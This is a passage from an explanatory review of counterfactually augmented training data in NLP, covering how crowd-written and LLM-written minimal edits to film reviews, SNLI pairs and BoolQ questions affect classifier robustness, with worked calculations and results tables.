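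The training set also has to contain equal numbers of originals and revisions. Suppose there are eleven times as many originals as revisions, so that "horror" occurs in 330 positive and 770 negative originals. Adding the same 100 revisions brings the totals to 400 positive and 800 negative, so 67% of the reviews with "horror" are still negative. This fits the last row of the results table, where the linear classifier scored 76.2% on revisions, compared with 87.3% after training on equal numbers. Naive Bayes fell from 91.2% to 48.4%, while BERT lost only about a point.

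### Revisions compared with more originals

Adding revisions doubles the training set, and more data usually helps, so the fair comparison is with a training set of 3,400 originals. Compared with that, the mixed set raised scores on revisions by 33 points for the linear classifier and 9 for BERT. Scores on originals were 1.4 and 1.7 points lower, respectively, a difference of seven or eight reviews out of 488, which could be due to chance.

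The classifiers could have gained on revisions partly by learning the workers' habits, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test revisions. After training on equal numbers of originals and revisions, all five classifiers did better on revisions. One likely reason is that workers often used plain sentiment words. "Great", "good" and "amazing" were among their most common insertions when making a review positive.

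### Sentence pairs

For SNLI, the researchers compared two training sets of about 8,300 pairs, one containing only original pairs and the other containing 1,666 originals with four revisions of each. BERT scored 77.8% on original test pairs after training on the first set and 73.5% after training on the second. Training on the second set instead of the first raised its score from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with a revised premise, but by only 3.5 points on pairs with a revised hypothesis. A BERT model trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 54.3% on the revised-premise pairs.

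Revised premises are hard for a model that relies on artifacts in the hypothesis. Each hypothesis appears with three premises, the original and two revisions, and has a different gold label each time. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis must give the same answer to all three, so it gets both revisions wrong when it gets the original right, and exactly one revision right when it gets the original wrong. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the full SNLI data scored 69.0% on originals, so it should score (1 − 0.69) / 2 = 15.5% on revised premises, close to the 15.4% it actually scored.

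A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the mixed set scored only 44.0% on originals, where always giving the most common label scores 34.7%. Kaushik and colleagues present this as a fall from 69% to 44%, but the classifier that scored 69% had sixty times as much training data. One trained on 8,300 originals scored 60.2%, so about 9 of the 25 points are due to having less data and about 16 to the revisions.

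The remaining advantage over always guessing the most common label probably comes from pairs where the hypothesis is not balanced in this way. When workers rewrote a hypothesis to fit a label, they could use the same habits as SNLI's original writers. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on the full SNLI data scored 53.2% on revised hypotheses, far above chance. "No", a known artifact of contradictions, was among the words workers added most often to make a hypothesis contradict its premise.

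### Telling revisions from originals

Kaushik and colleagues also worry that a model might recognize which reviews are revisions and treat them differently. In the table of invented counts, "horror" is uninformative only when originals and revisions are pooled. The word still predicts a negative label among originals and a positive one among revisions, so a model that could tell them apart could use it to predict the label in both groups.

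The researchers tested whether trained classifiers could tell originals from revisions. On the film reviews, where chance is 50%, BERT reached 77.3% accuracy and the linear classifier 67.4%. The differences were harder to detect on SNLI, where BERT scored 64.8% on revised premises and 69.7% on revised hypotheses, close to the 66.7% expected from always giving the more common answer. Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, also reports previously undescribed annotation artifacts in such edited reviews.

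An accuracy of 77.3% would be enough to restore part of the link between "horror" and negative labels. Suppose a model identifies originals and revisions equally well, whatever their sentiment. Of the "horror" reviews it classifies as originals, 77.3% are originals and 22.7% are revisions. The share with a negative label is then 0.773 × 0.70 + 0.227 × 0.30 = 0.61, compared with 0.70 before pairing and 0.50 if the model can't tell originals from revisions. A linear classifier can't exploit this directly because it gives "horror" the same weight in every review, but BERT can let the effect of one word depend on the others.

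This does not show that BERT handled originals and revisions separately when it was learning sentiment. But high scores on both can't rule it out, because a model that did so would also score well on both. Such a model would do worse on new, unedited text, because it would tend to treat that text like the originals and rely on the same spurious correlations.

### Reviews from other sites

The researchers tested their sentiment classifiers on out-of-distribution data, meaning text from a different source than the training reviews. They used Twitter posts, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of products such as appliances and gift cards. The table compares training on 3,400 originals with training on the mixed set of the same size.

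| Test data | Linear, originals only | Linear, mixed | BERT, originals only | BERT, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Models trained on the mixed set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five classifiers and three sources. The largest gain was 16.8 points, for the small neural network on Amazon reviews. These results are evidence against the models having kept two separate sets of rules, because a model that did so should have gained little on unedited text.

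In a follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) give a formal model and an intuitive reason for the gains. Words for film genres don't apply to most consumer products, but "excellent" and "awful" mean much the same in reviews of either. They tested the idea by replacing parts of the training reviews with noise. Replacing the passages that people had marked as carrying the sentiment lowered a linear classifier's score by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing everything else lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp, so the other words had evidently helped mainly with film reviews.

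The size of the training benefit is much less certain, because later comparisons have often failed to reproduce it. For instance, in *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) averaged ten training runs of BERT on equal amounts of data and found no gain on Amazon, a loss of 1.1 points on Yelp and a gain of 1.6 on Twitter.

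## Why training on rewritten examples often fails to help

Anyone with a budget for training data can spend it on editing existing examples or on new ones. For film reviews, early comparisons favored the edits, but later ones were less clear. For natural language inference (NLI), a comparison using training sets of equal size found no advantage for the edits.

### Edits against ordinary sentence pairs

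In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) reused the SNLI pairs that crowd workers had rewritten for Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton. They trained RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design but more initial training text, on three sets. One had 8,300 original and revised pairs, another had 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the third had only the 1,700 originals. They drew five samples of the ordinary pairs and trained the model 20 times in each round, with varying settings. They tested it on MultiNLI, which is more varied than SNLI.

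Training on the 1,700 originals plus the 6,600 revisions gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

Repetition may be part of the reason, since a minimal edit keeps most of the original sentence. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the augmented set, about 70% of the 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. The proportion was similar for sequences of two and three words. Three training sets are too few to establish that this lack of variety limited the model's performance.

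On most of the diagnostic tests, the two sets of equal size again gave similar results. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which leaves the gold label unchanged. On this test, the model trained on the augmented set did worse than the one trained on ordinary pairs. It also did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so adding the revisions had made the model less robust.

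### The price of an edit

Edited examples might still be better value if they are cheap enough to produce. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) tested this with BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions from web searches. Crowd workers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer, producing a set of about 17,000 questions from 4,000 originals. They worked with a model in the loop, editing until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the correct answer.

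Let a new question cost 1 and an edit cost *r*. A group made of one new question and *c* − 1 edits costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, so a budget *b* buys

N = bc / (1 + (c − 1)r)

questions. Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 per edited question and guessed that a new one would cost $0.60, which makes *r* one third. With groups of four, a budget of 1,500 then buys 3,000 questions instead of 1,500. At that price, training on the edited groups was about 10% more effective on Gardner and colleagues' contrast set for BoolQ, and about 5% more effective on yes-or-no questions from MultiRC, another reading test.

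The edited groups kept an advantage as long as an edited question cost no more than about 60% as much as a new one. When the costs were equal, so that a budget bought the same number of questions either way, the two methods did about equally well. The advantage evidently came from having more questions, since an edited question improved the model no more than a new one did. For NLI, editing may have no advantage, because Huang and colleagues assume, citing a separate data-collection study, that workers take about as long to edit a pair as to write one.

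Khashabi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the full sets. The original and edited training sets are about the same size (9,400 and 9,700 questions). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training questions | Original BoolQ | Crowd-edited BoolQ | Expert contrast set | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BoolQ | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| Crowd-edited BoolQ | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
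| Both | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 78.8 |

Training on the crowd's edits raised the score on other edits by the same crowd by almost ten points. On the experts' edits, the score fell by 1.8 points, or about six of the 339 questions. The model had apparently learned something about how these workers edit. It had also learned something more general, because its score on the unedited MultiRC questions rose by six points. Training on the combined set, which had twice as much data, gave the best score on three of the four tests.

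### How editing one word hides another

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can do harm. Suppose a premise describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker turns this entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have worked, but because the worker didn't change it, "two" appears once under each label and looks irrelevant in the training data.

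Pairing also removed the link between the word "horror" and the label in the film reviews, as intended, but it removes valid links as well as spurious ones.

Joshi and He make this precise with a linear model. The label *y* is +1 or −1, equally often. Robust features, *x*ᵣ, relate to the label in the same way in all data, while the relation of spurious features, *x*ₛ, may change. In the training data, both follow normal distributions with unit variance whose means depend on the label:

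xᵣ ~ N(yμᵣ, I) and xₛ ~ N(yμₛ, I),

where μᵣ and μₛ are lists of means whose squares add up to 1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and least-squares regression chooses the weights.

An edit changes the label from *y* to −*y* and gives the edited features values typical of the new label. If it changes all the robust features and nothing else, each spurious feature occurs equally often with both labels. Regression then gives the spurious features no weight and recovers the ideal weights for the robust ones. If the edit changes only some of the robust features, the robust features left unchanged also lose their correlation with the label.

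For a worked case, take four robust features, each with a mean of ½ under one label and −½ under the other, and one spurious feature with means of 1 and −1. Each robust feature then carries a quarter of the robust signal, measured by squared means. The definitions give these weights:

| Training data | First robust feature | Other three, each | Spurious feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
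| Edits of all four robust features | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits of the first robust feature only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The error is the average squared gap between a model's output and the ideal model's output, on new data where the spurious feature is pure noise. In the last row, the model's weight is 0.15 too high on the first feature and 0.25 too low on each of the others. The ideal output minus the model's output therefore has a mean of ½ × (3 × 0.25 − 0.15) = 0.30 when *y* is +1, and −0.30 when *y* is −1. Its variance is 0.15² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.21. The error is the squared mean plus the variance, 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, which is nearly twice the error without any edits.

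If the edited features carry a share *a* of the robust signal, the error is (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)). This is larger than the error without edits, 1/6, whenever *a* is below one half, so edits do harm when they miss more than half of the valid evidence. Joshi and He report a higher threshold, 0.767, because one step in their appendix treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the new data, although they are correlated because both follow the label. Incomplete edits are therefore less harmful than the published result implies.

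How much the edits help or hurt also depends on what the spurious feature does in the new data. If the sign of the output is the model's answer, the weights in the worked case lead to these percentages of correct answers:

| Training data | Spurious link still holds | Spurious feature is noise | Spurious link is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92 | 76 | 50 |
| Edits of all four robust features | 84 | 84 | 84 |
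| Edits of the first robust feature only | 69 | 69 | 69 |

A model trained on incomplete edits has steady but low accuracy. It beats an ordinarily trained model only where the spurious link is reversed, as it was for "horror" in the revised film reviews. It can therefore do much better on revised items and still do worse on ordinary text from a new source.

### Training on one kind of edit

To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI revisions by the kind of change and trained RoBERTa on one kind at a time. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits, and a baseline set had 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on test pairs with each kind of edit.

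| Training set | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Number words | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions, such as adding "tall" before "man", scored 79.3% on insertions but only 55.0% on negation, 14 points below the baseline. It beat the baseline on deletions, which are insertions in reverse. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because the category is broad enough to include many of the other changes.

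The negation test has only 80 items, so a gap of 14 points is 11 items. The gap remained when Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five other samples of training data. Accuracy averaged 57.8% after training on insertions and 66.8% after training on ordinary pairs. Some of the other gaps did not remain, and the model trained on word swaps did better than the baseline on insertions in the repeated experiment.

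Edits made up half of each training set. When they made up only a tenth of a set of 7,000 examples, training on insertions gave a negation score of 77.3%, the same as ordinary training. This fits the linear model, because the links that edits would otherwise cancel remain when a large majority of the examples are originals.

On BoolQ, training on one kind of edit often helped with the others. Replacing 683 of the 9,427 training questions with word-swap edits raised accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested, including number words, from 61.0% to 70.8%. Negation edits helped less and slightly lowered accuracy on word swaps and phrase replacements. Incomplete edits can make a model ignore other valid evidence, but the effect depends on the task and on the share of edits in the training data.

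### When the edit becomes the shortcut

The SNLI revisions made models worse at handling negation, and the models' tendency to ignore evidence doesn't fully explain this. Workers often added "no" to create a contradiction, and Joshi and He found that the revisions made negation an even stronger sign of the contradiction label.

RoBERTa learned the stronger link between negation and contradiction. On the test that appends "and false is not true", it scored 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on the augmented set. On MultiNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, its score fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The revisions also strengthened a link between entailment and hypotheses that repeat the premise's words.

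Classifiers for abusive posts have a similar problem, with more serious consequences. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to detect sexism and hate speech. They replaced some of the ordinary training examples with an equal number of human-edited ones. One edit changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport", which is no longer sexist. They measured macro F1, an average over the two labels that rises as a model misses fewer posts and wrongly flags fewer. With the edits, macro F1 for sexism fell from 0.84 to 0.81 on posts from the same source as the training data, but rose from 0.56 to 0.66 on posts from a different source. For hate speech, it fell from 0.98 to 0.93 on the same source and rose from 0.63 to 0.66 on a different one.

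About 79% of the sexism edits involved a gender word. A model trained on such edits can learn to treat gender words as a sign of sexism, although most mentions of women are harmless. A second study, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), looked only at posts from other sources that mention gender or a social group.

| BERT classifier | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Abusive posts missed |
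|---|---|---|
| Sexism, ordinary data | 16% | 64% |
| Sexism, with edits | 37% | 33% |
| Hate speech, ordinary data | 36% | 44% |
| Hate speech, with edits | 43% | 24% |

On the sexism test, training on the edited examples led the model to wrongly flag about 220 more of the 1,046 harmless posts and correctly flag about 365 more of the 1,178 sexist ones. A greater readiness to flag posts explains only part of this change, because the average of the error rates on harmless and sexist posts fell from 40% to 35%.

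Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. Some people mention their gender or ethnicity when reporting abuse, and a platform that deletes flagged posts would silence more of them. The one clear exception to the rise in false alarms was on HateCheck, a set of test cases written to probe hate-speech models, where training on the edits reduced BERT's false alarms from 24% to 8%. BERT stopped flagging some friendly statements, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, which may have taught the model to tell affection from hostility.

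### The evidence from noise

Kaushik and colleagues gave a more favorable account in their follow-up to the film-review project. In their linear model, a hidden common cause influences both a causal feature, such as a review's sentiment words, and a non-causal one, such as its genre. Only the causal feature determines the label. Regression gives the non-causal feature no weight when the causal one is measured exactly, but gives it some weight when the measurement is noisy, because the non-causal feature carries information about the causal one's true value.

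One argument is that a network trained on limited text represents sentiment imperfectly, which has much the same effect as measuring it with noise. An edit changes the sentiment but not the common cause of sentiment and genre, so genre no longer predicts the label, and the network stops giving it weight even when the measurement is noisy.

If so, replacing the edited passages with random words should hurt performance most on text from other sources, as it did for the linear classifier. BERT's results fit too. It lost 18.4 points on film reviews and 31.4 on Yelp when the noise was in the edited passages of its training reviews, compared with 16.1 and 13.6 when the noise was in the rest of the text. Similar experiments on NLI gave larger losses for noise in the passages people had marked as decisive, but Kaushik and colleagues had selected pairs with at least ten marked words. In many of those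 pairs, the marked words outnumbered the rest, so noise in them replaced more of the text.

These results show that the edited passages hold evidence that transfers to other sources, but not that the unedited passages hold none. BERT's loss of 13.6 points on Yelp suggests that some of the words the workers left alone were useful there too, though random words may also harm training by making the text unnatural. Kaushik and colleagues' model has one causal feature, which the edit always changes, while Joshi and He's has several, some of which the edit can miss. The two models have the same implications for edits that change every causal feature, so the remaining difference is how much of the valid evidence real workers change.

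Kaushik and colleagues found gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp text, which suggests that their edits covered enough of the ways people express sentiment. A review usually expresses its sentiment several times, and workers had to change most of those expressions to make the new label fit, whereas changing one detail is enough in an SNLI pair. This difference may explain why the evidence for training on edits is stronger in sentiment analysis, although Qiu and colleagues found little gain for BERT on the same kinds of text.

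### More varied edits and joint training

If training on rewritten examples fails because the edits cover too little, more varied edits should help. Joshi and He tested this by adding one kind of edit at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the edits became more varied, and training on all the kinds together gave higher accuracy than training on ordinary pairs. Sen and colleagues found in 2021 that a mixture of edits worked best for detecting hate speech, while edits to gender words worked best for detecting sexism. In 2022 they found that the mixture also reduced false alarms in hate speech detection without lowering the overall score.

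Another remedy is to drop the requirement that edits be minimal. Jin and colleagues use a language model to rewrite examples so that the label changes but the suspect words stay. The order and wording of the rest can vary.

The training method can change instead of the data. Qiu and colleagues point out that an original and its revision differ only in the edited words, so standard training can separate them by giving those words large weights and ignoring the rest. Their method, PairCFR, puts each original and its revisions in the same batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. It then adds a second objective, called a contrastive loss:

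L = λL_contrastive + (1 − λ)L_standard.

The contrastive part rewards the model for making its internal representations similar for texts with the same label and different for texts with different labels. A batch contains many unrelated texts besides the revisions, and having to separate those by label encourages the model to use more than the edited words. This should limit the damage from incomplete edits.

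The table shows average accuracy on out-of-distribution data, from four sources for sentiment and five for NLI. The training sets are the same size. The second row gives the accuracy of the better of two contrastive methods that use no label-changing edits.

| Training | BERT, sentiment | BERT, NLI | RoBERTa, sentiment | RoBERTa, NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, standard | 85.4 | 52.4 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
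| Ordinary data, contrastive | 86.4 | 52.4 | 89.5 | 65.9 |
| Edited data, standard | 86.3 | 52.7 | 87.6 | 63.8 |
| Edited data, PairCFR | 87.7 | 55.6 | 89.9 | 66.8 |

PairCFR had the best average in every column. For RoBERTa, however, training without any edits achieved most of the gain over ordinary training, and PairCFR led the contrastive methods by 0.4 points on sentiment and 0.9 on NLI. The edits contributed more for BERT. Under standard training, RoBERTa scored 52.5% on the NLI negation test with ordinary data and 45.8% with edited data, which matches Huang and colleagues' finding. PairCFR raised the score to 55.2%.

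Qiu and colleagues also increased the number of revisions per SNLI original from one to four. The average score of T5, another language model, rose from 58.6% to 64.5% across five tests, compared with 61.2% after training on 20,000 ordinary pairs. They credit the variety of the edits, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples. Most of the lead over the ordinary pairs comes from one test, on word overlap, where the edited set was 14 points ahead. On the other four, the two sets were within two points of each other, even though the ordinary set was more than twice as large.

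### When human-written edits help

Edits are most useful when examples are scarce. In Joshi and He's experiments, training on augmented SNLI data gave better results on MultiNLI than training on ordinary pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. Above that, ordinary pairs did better, because adding them brings in more kinds of valid evidence, while additional edits tend to repeat the same few changes. Khashabi and colleagues suggest using edits where new examples are hard to get, such as in languages with little data or when a developer has only a few real user questions.

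Results conflict on whether larger edited sets help question answering. Joshi and He found that training on more BoolQ edits gave worse results on MultiRC than ordinary training, whereas training on Khashabi and colleagues' full edited set improved results by six points. Both used the same edited questions and a subset of MultiRC. Joshi and He measured F1 instead of accuracy, but it is not clear that this explains the difference.

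Edited examples help less when the starting model is stronger. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 59.7% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs and 60.2% after training on data augmented with edited pairs, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 73.8% with the ordinary pairs but only 70.0% with the augmented data. Joshi and He infer that RoBERTa could already use varied evidence in the ordinary pairs that the edits did not cover.

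The case for training on edits is strongest when the new data break the patterns that the workers left intact and the edited words keep their meaning. Sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews and applied to product reviews fit this description, and *CREST* (2023) reports that adding human-written edits improved a film-review model on every out-of-distribution dataset it tested. NLI fits less well, and edits written by language models can also fail there. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), training on such edits made classifiers less robust on English NLI, although it generally helped on a second task.

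## Edits written and checked by machines

Gardner and colleagues objected to automating edits that change the gold label, because a program that could write them reliably would usually have to be able to do the task already. Most programs in 2020 could not. Current language models get well over 90% of simple NLI items right, so they can write label-changing edits cheaply and in large numbers, and they can also check the labels. But a model that writes or checks a test influences which items are included, and its mistakes may resemble those of the models being tested.

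### Templates and word swaps

One way to avoid the objection is for a person to choose one label for a whole family of sentences. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that does this. A user writes a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", with a list of words for each slot, and the program produces every combination. Sentences from this template, such as "I didn't love the food", are negative by design, so the program doesn't have to determine the label. A language model can suggest words for a slot, which the user then sorts into positive, negative and neutral.

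CheckList has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with known labels, aimed at a single skill such as handling negation.
- An invariance test might replace one place name with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect should go a known way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

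The last two types compare a model's predictions before and after a change, so they also work on unlabeled text. The table shows how often five sentiment classifiers failed one test of each type. The first three classifiers are commercial services as they stood in late 2019.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
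| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

BERT and RoBERTa had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on ordinary test data, which gave no hint of the gap in the first row.

Failure rates on templates tend to be very high or very low, because the items are near-copies of each other. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested classifiers that decide whether two questions ask the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate on ordinary data (91.1% and 91.3%). But BERT failed every time it had to compare a question about someone's life "before becoming an agent" with one about their life "after becoming an agent", while RoBERTa never failed. The items share one sentence frame, so each model's failure rate probably reflects a single fact about that model, however many items there were.

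### Early prompted edits

Templates produce only the kinds of sentence that their writers thought of. Polyjuice, a 2021 generator, made more varied edits, but people still had to label them. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) tried to produce varied edits with known labels by prompting GPT-3. They gave it the instructions that Kaushik's crowd workers had received, four worked examples, and a list of words to use. The words came from texts that a search program had found, which were similar to the original but had a different label.

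When Dixit and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 41% of the edited film reviews and 40% of the edited NLI pairs had the wrong label. Reviews have only two possible labels, so random labels would be wrong half the time. Adding 1,700 of these reviews to the training data still made a classifier more accurate. Its accuracy on film-review sentences from another collection rose from 84.6% to 90.8%, compared with 88.2% for human-written edits. On the experts' contrast set, it rose from 81.4% to 84.6%, compared with 86.7% for human edits.

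Dixit and colleagues credit the gains to the variety of the edits. The edits were only about 7% of the training data, which limited the damage from wrong labels. Such errors do more damage in a test set. If 40% of the labels were wrong, a model that answered every item correctly would score 60%.

### A pipeline for known artifacts

By 2025 stronger models were available for the writing. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used them to target specific artifacts in SNLI. The first step is to find pairs of adjacent words in the hypotheses that predict a label. Each word pair *w* gets a score for each label *l*:

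log count(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) ).

Here count(w, l) is how often the pair occurs under the label, and p(l) is the label's overall share, about one third. The second factor measures how much more common the label is when the pair is present.

An older score multiplies that factor by the count itself, which favors common phrases. It ranks "in the" as the strongest sign of contradiction because the phrase occurs 33,127 times, although only 42% of those are in contradictions. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. With natural logarithms, the newer score is about 7.5 × 1.1 = 8.3 for "nobody is" and about 9.5 × 0.23 = 2.2 for "in the".

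The second step is to sample examples that contain the highest-scoring pairs and give each a new label. Entailment becomes contradiction and vice versa, and the neutral examples are split evenly between those two labels.

Then GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrites the premise to fit the new label, changing as few words as possible and leaving the hypothesis unchanged. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it added the word "inside" to a premise about two boys on a trampoline. The suspect words now occur once under each of two labels, so they no longer predict either. The same cancellation removed the link between "horror" and negative reviews.

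Finally, GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge whether the edit is small, the sentence is natural and the label is right. An example is kept only if both approve. The model that wrote the edit is one of its two judges. Román Jaimes also checked the test examples by hand but reported no error rate.

The judges must treat the premise as a complete description of the scene, so anything it leaves out does not exist. This rule changes the task. In SNLI's own instructions, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral given "Two dogs are running through a field". Under the judges' rule there is no stick, so the pair becomes a contradiction. Román Jaimes thinks the rule reflects how people reason about SNLI's photo captions, but applying it strictly would leave few neutral pairs.

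Román Jaimes tested the edits by taking a small classifier already trained on SNLI and training it further on 14,631 originals and their edits. In a second version, the training data also included an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, resampled for each pass through the data. The contrast sets are 468 originals, each with one edit.

| Training | Ordinary SNLI accuracy | Contrast-set accuracy | Contrast consistency |
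|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Further training on originals and edits | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| The same, with fresh SNLI pairs mixed in | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary pairs prevented most of the loss on SNLI. The gain in consistency is harder to interpret, because the same pipeline produced the training and test edits, with the same writer, judges and kinds of word pair. None of the edits has a neutral gold label, so the classifier could have improved just by answering "neutral" less often. Similarly, training on the crowd-edited BoolQ questions had helped much more with that crowd's edits than with the experts' edits. A test on human-written SNLI edits would have shown how far the gain extends.

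Román Jaimes also reads the gap between 81.6% accuracy and 63.5% consistency as a sign that the classifier is often right for the wrong reasons. With two items per set, the lowest possible consistency at that accuracy is 2 × 81.6 − 100 = 63.2%, so the classifier almost never got both items in a pair wrong. We would expect this if its answer often stayed the same when the premise changed, and it is better evidence than the size of the gap. Consistency was still close to its minimum after the extra training, so the remaining errors followed the same pattern.

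### Rewriting without minimal edits

Román Jaimes picked the suspect words from counts in the data. In CoBA, Jin and colleagues instead train several classifiers of different designs and measure which words most affect each one's prediction. They treat words that a majority of the classifiers rely on as real evidence for the label, and words that matter only to a minority as suspect. A language model then breaks the text into short statements, each with a subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger / feels / incredibly fresh". It changes the statements containing evidence, keeps those containing suspect words, and writes a new text from the result.

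The vote is meant to make the data useful for more than one model, since different classifiers rely on different words. In long film reviews, all four classifiers that Jin and colleagues compared shared only 7–9% of the most important words. But a majority can still share a shortcut. If every classifier trained on SNLI has learned to predict contradiction from "sleeping", the vote will count "sleeping" as real evidence, and the model will edit the word it should have kept.

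Adding the new texts raised BERT's accuracy on the human-edited test items from 52.3% to 87.2% for film reviews and from 70.2% to 75.8% for SNLI. The film-review gain is hard to trust because the starting accuracy is unusually low. The reported gain on ordinary MultiNLI data, from 82.4% to 91.1%, is also surprising. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained 18 models on MultiNLI for *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, and the best of them, a much stronger model than BERT, scored 90.8%.

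Edits that change the label may not be the most helpful. Jin and colleagues trained models on IMDb reviews and tested them on two other sources using AUROC, on which random guessing scores 50. They also tried AugGPT, in which a language model rephrases examples without changing their labels.

| Added training data | SST-2 film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 61.2 |
| AugGPT | 83.0 | 71.6 |
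| CoBA | 83.2 | 74.0 |

Most of the improvement on both sources did not require changing any label. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively check how accurately the language model took texts apart and rewrote them, so wrong labels may have limited CoBA's performance.

### Rewording that should keep the answer

Gardner and colleagues thought edits that preserve the gold label were safe to automate. Even with these edits, it can be hard to tell whether a drop in scores comes from the tested model or from the edit. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used the language model Llama 3.3 to reword three tests in two ways. One version replaced words with synonyms. The other kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for instance by making an active sentence passive. The researchers then ran 23 models on the originals and both versions.

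| Test | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD, finding answers in a passage (F1) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA, clinical cases scored out of 50 | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface wording than on an abstract grasp of language. One of their examples suggests that the edits themselves could make questions harder. A question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. Llama was instructed to keep technical terms when it wrote the synonym version, but it changed this answer to "Ladder of necessities" and changed "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". The correct option is still D, but a psychology student might also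 hesitate to choose it.

Damage to the questions would explain the pattern of drops at least as well. All 18 models that scored above 60% on the original MMLU lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, even though they range in size from 4 billion to well over 200 billion parameters. If rewording had spoiled about a tenth of the questions, models of very different ability would lose roughly that much. The models could also show this pattern if they all depended on familiar terms, and only human scores on the reworded questions would tell the two explanations apart.

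Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models' scores fell more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop. Part of this is a floor effect. The two weakest models scored 13.3% and 25.7% on four-option questions, where random guessing averages 25%, so their scores had little room to fall.

Model rankings hardly changed on MMLU but changed more on the other two tests. On SQuAD, for example, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th after the synonym edits.

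### Filtering by a classifier

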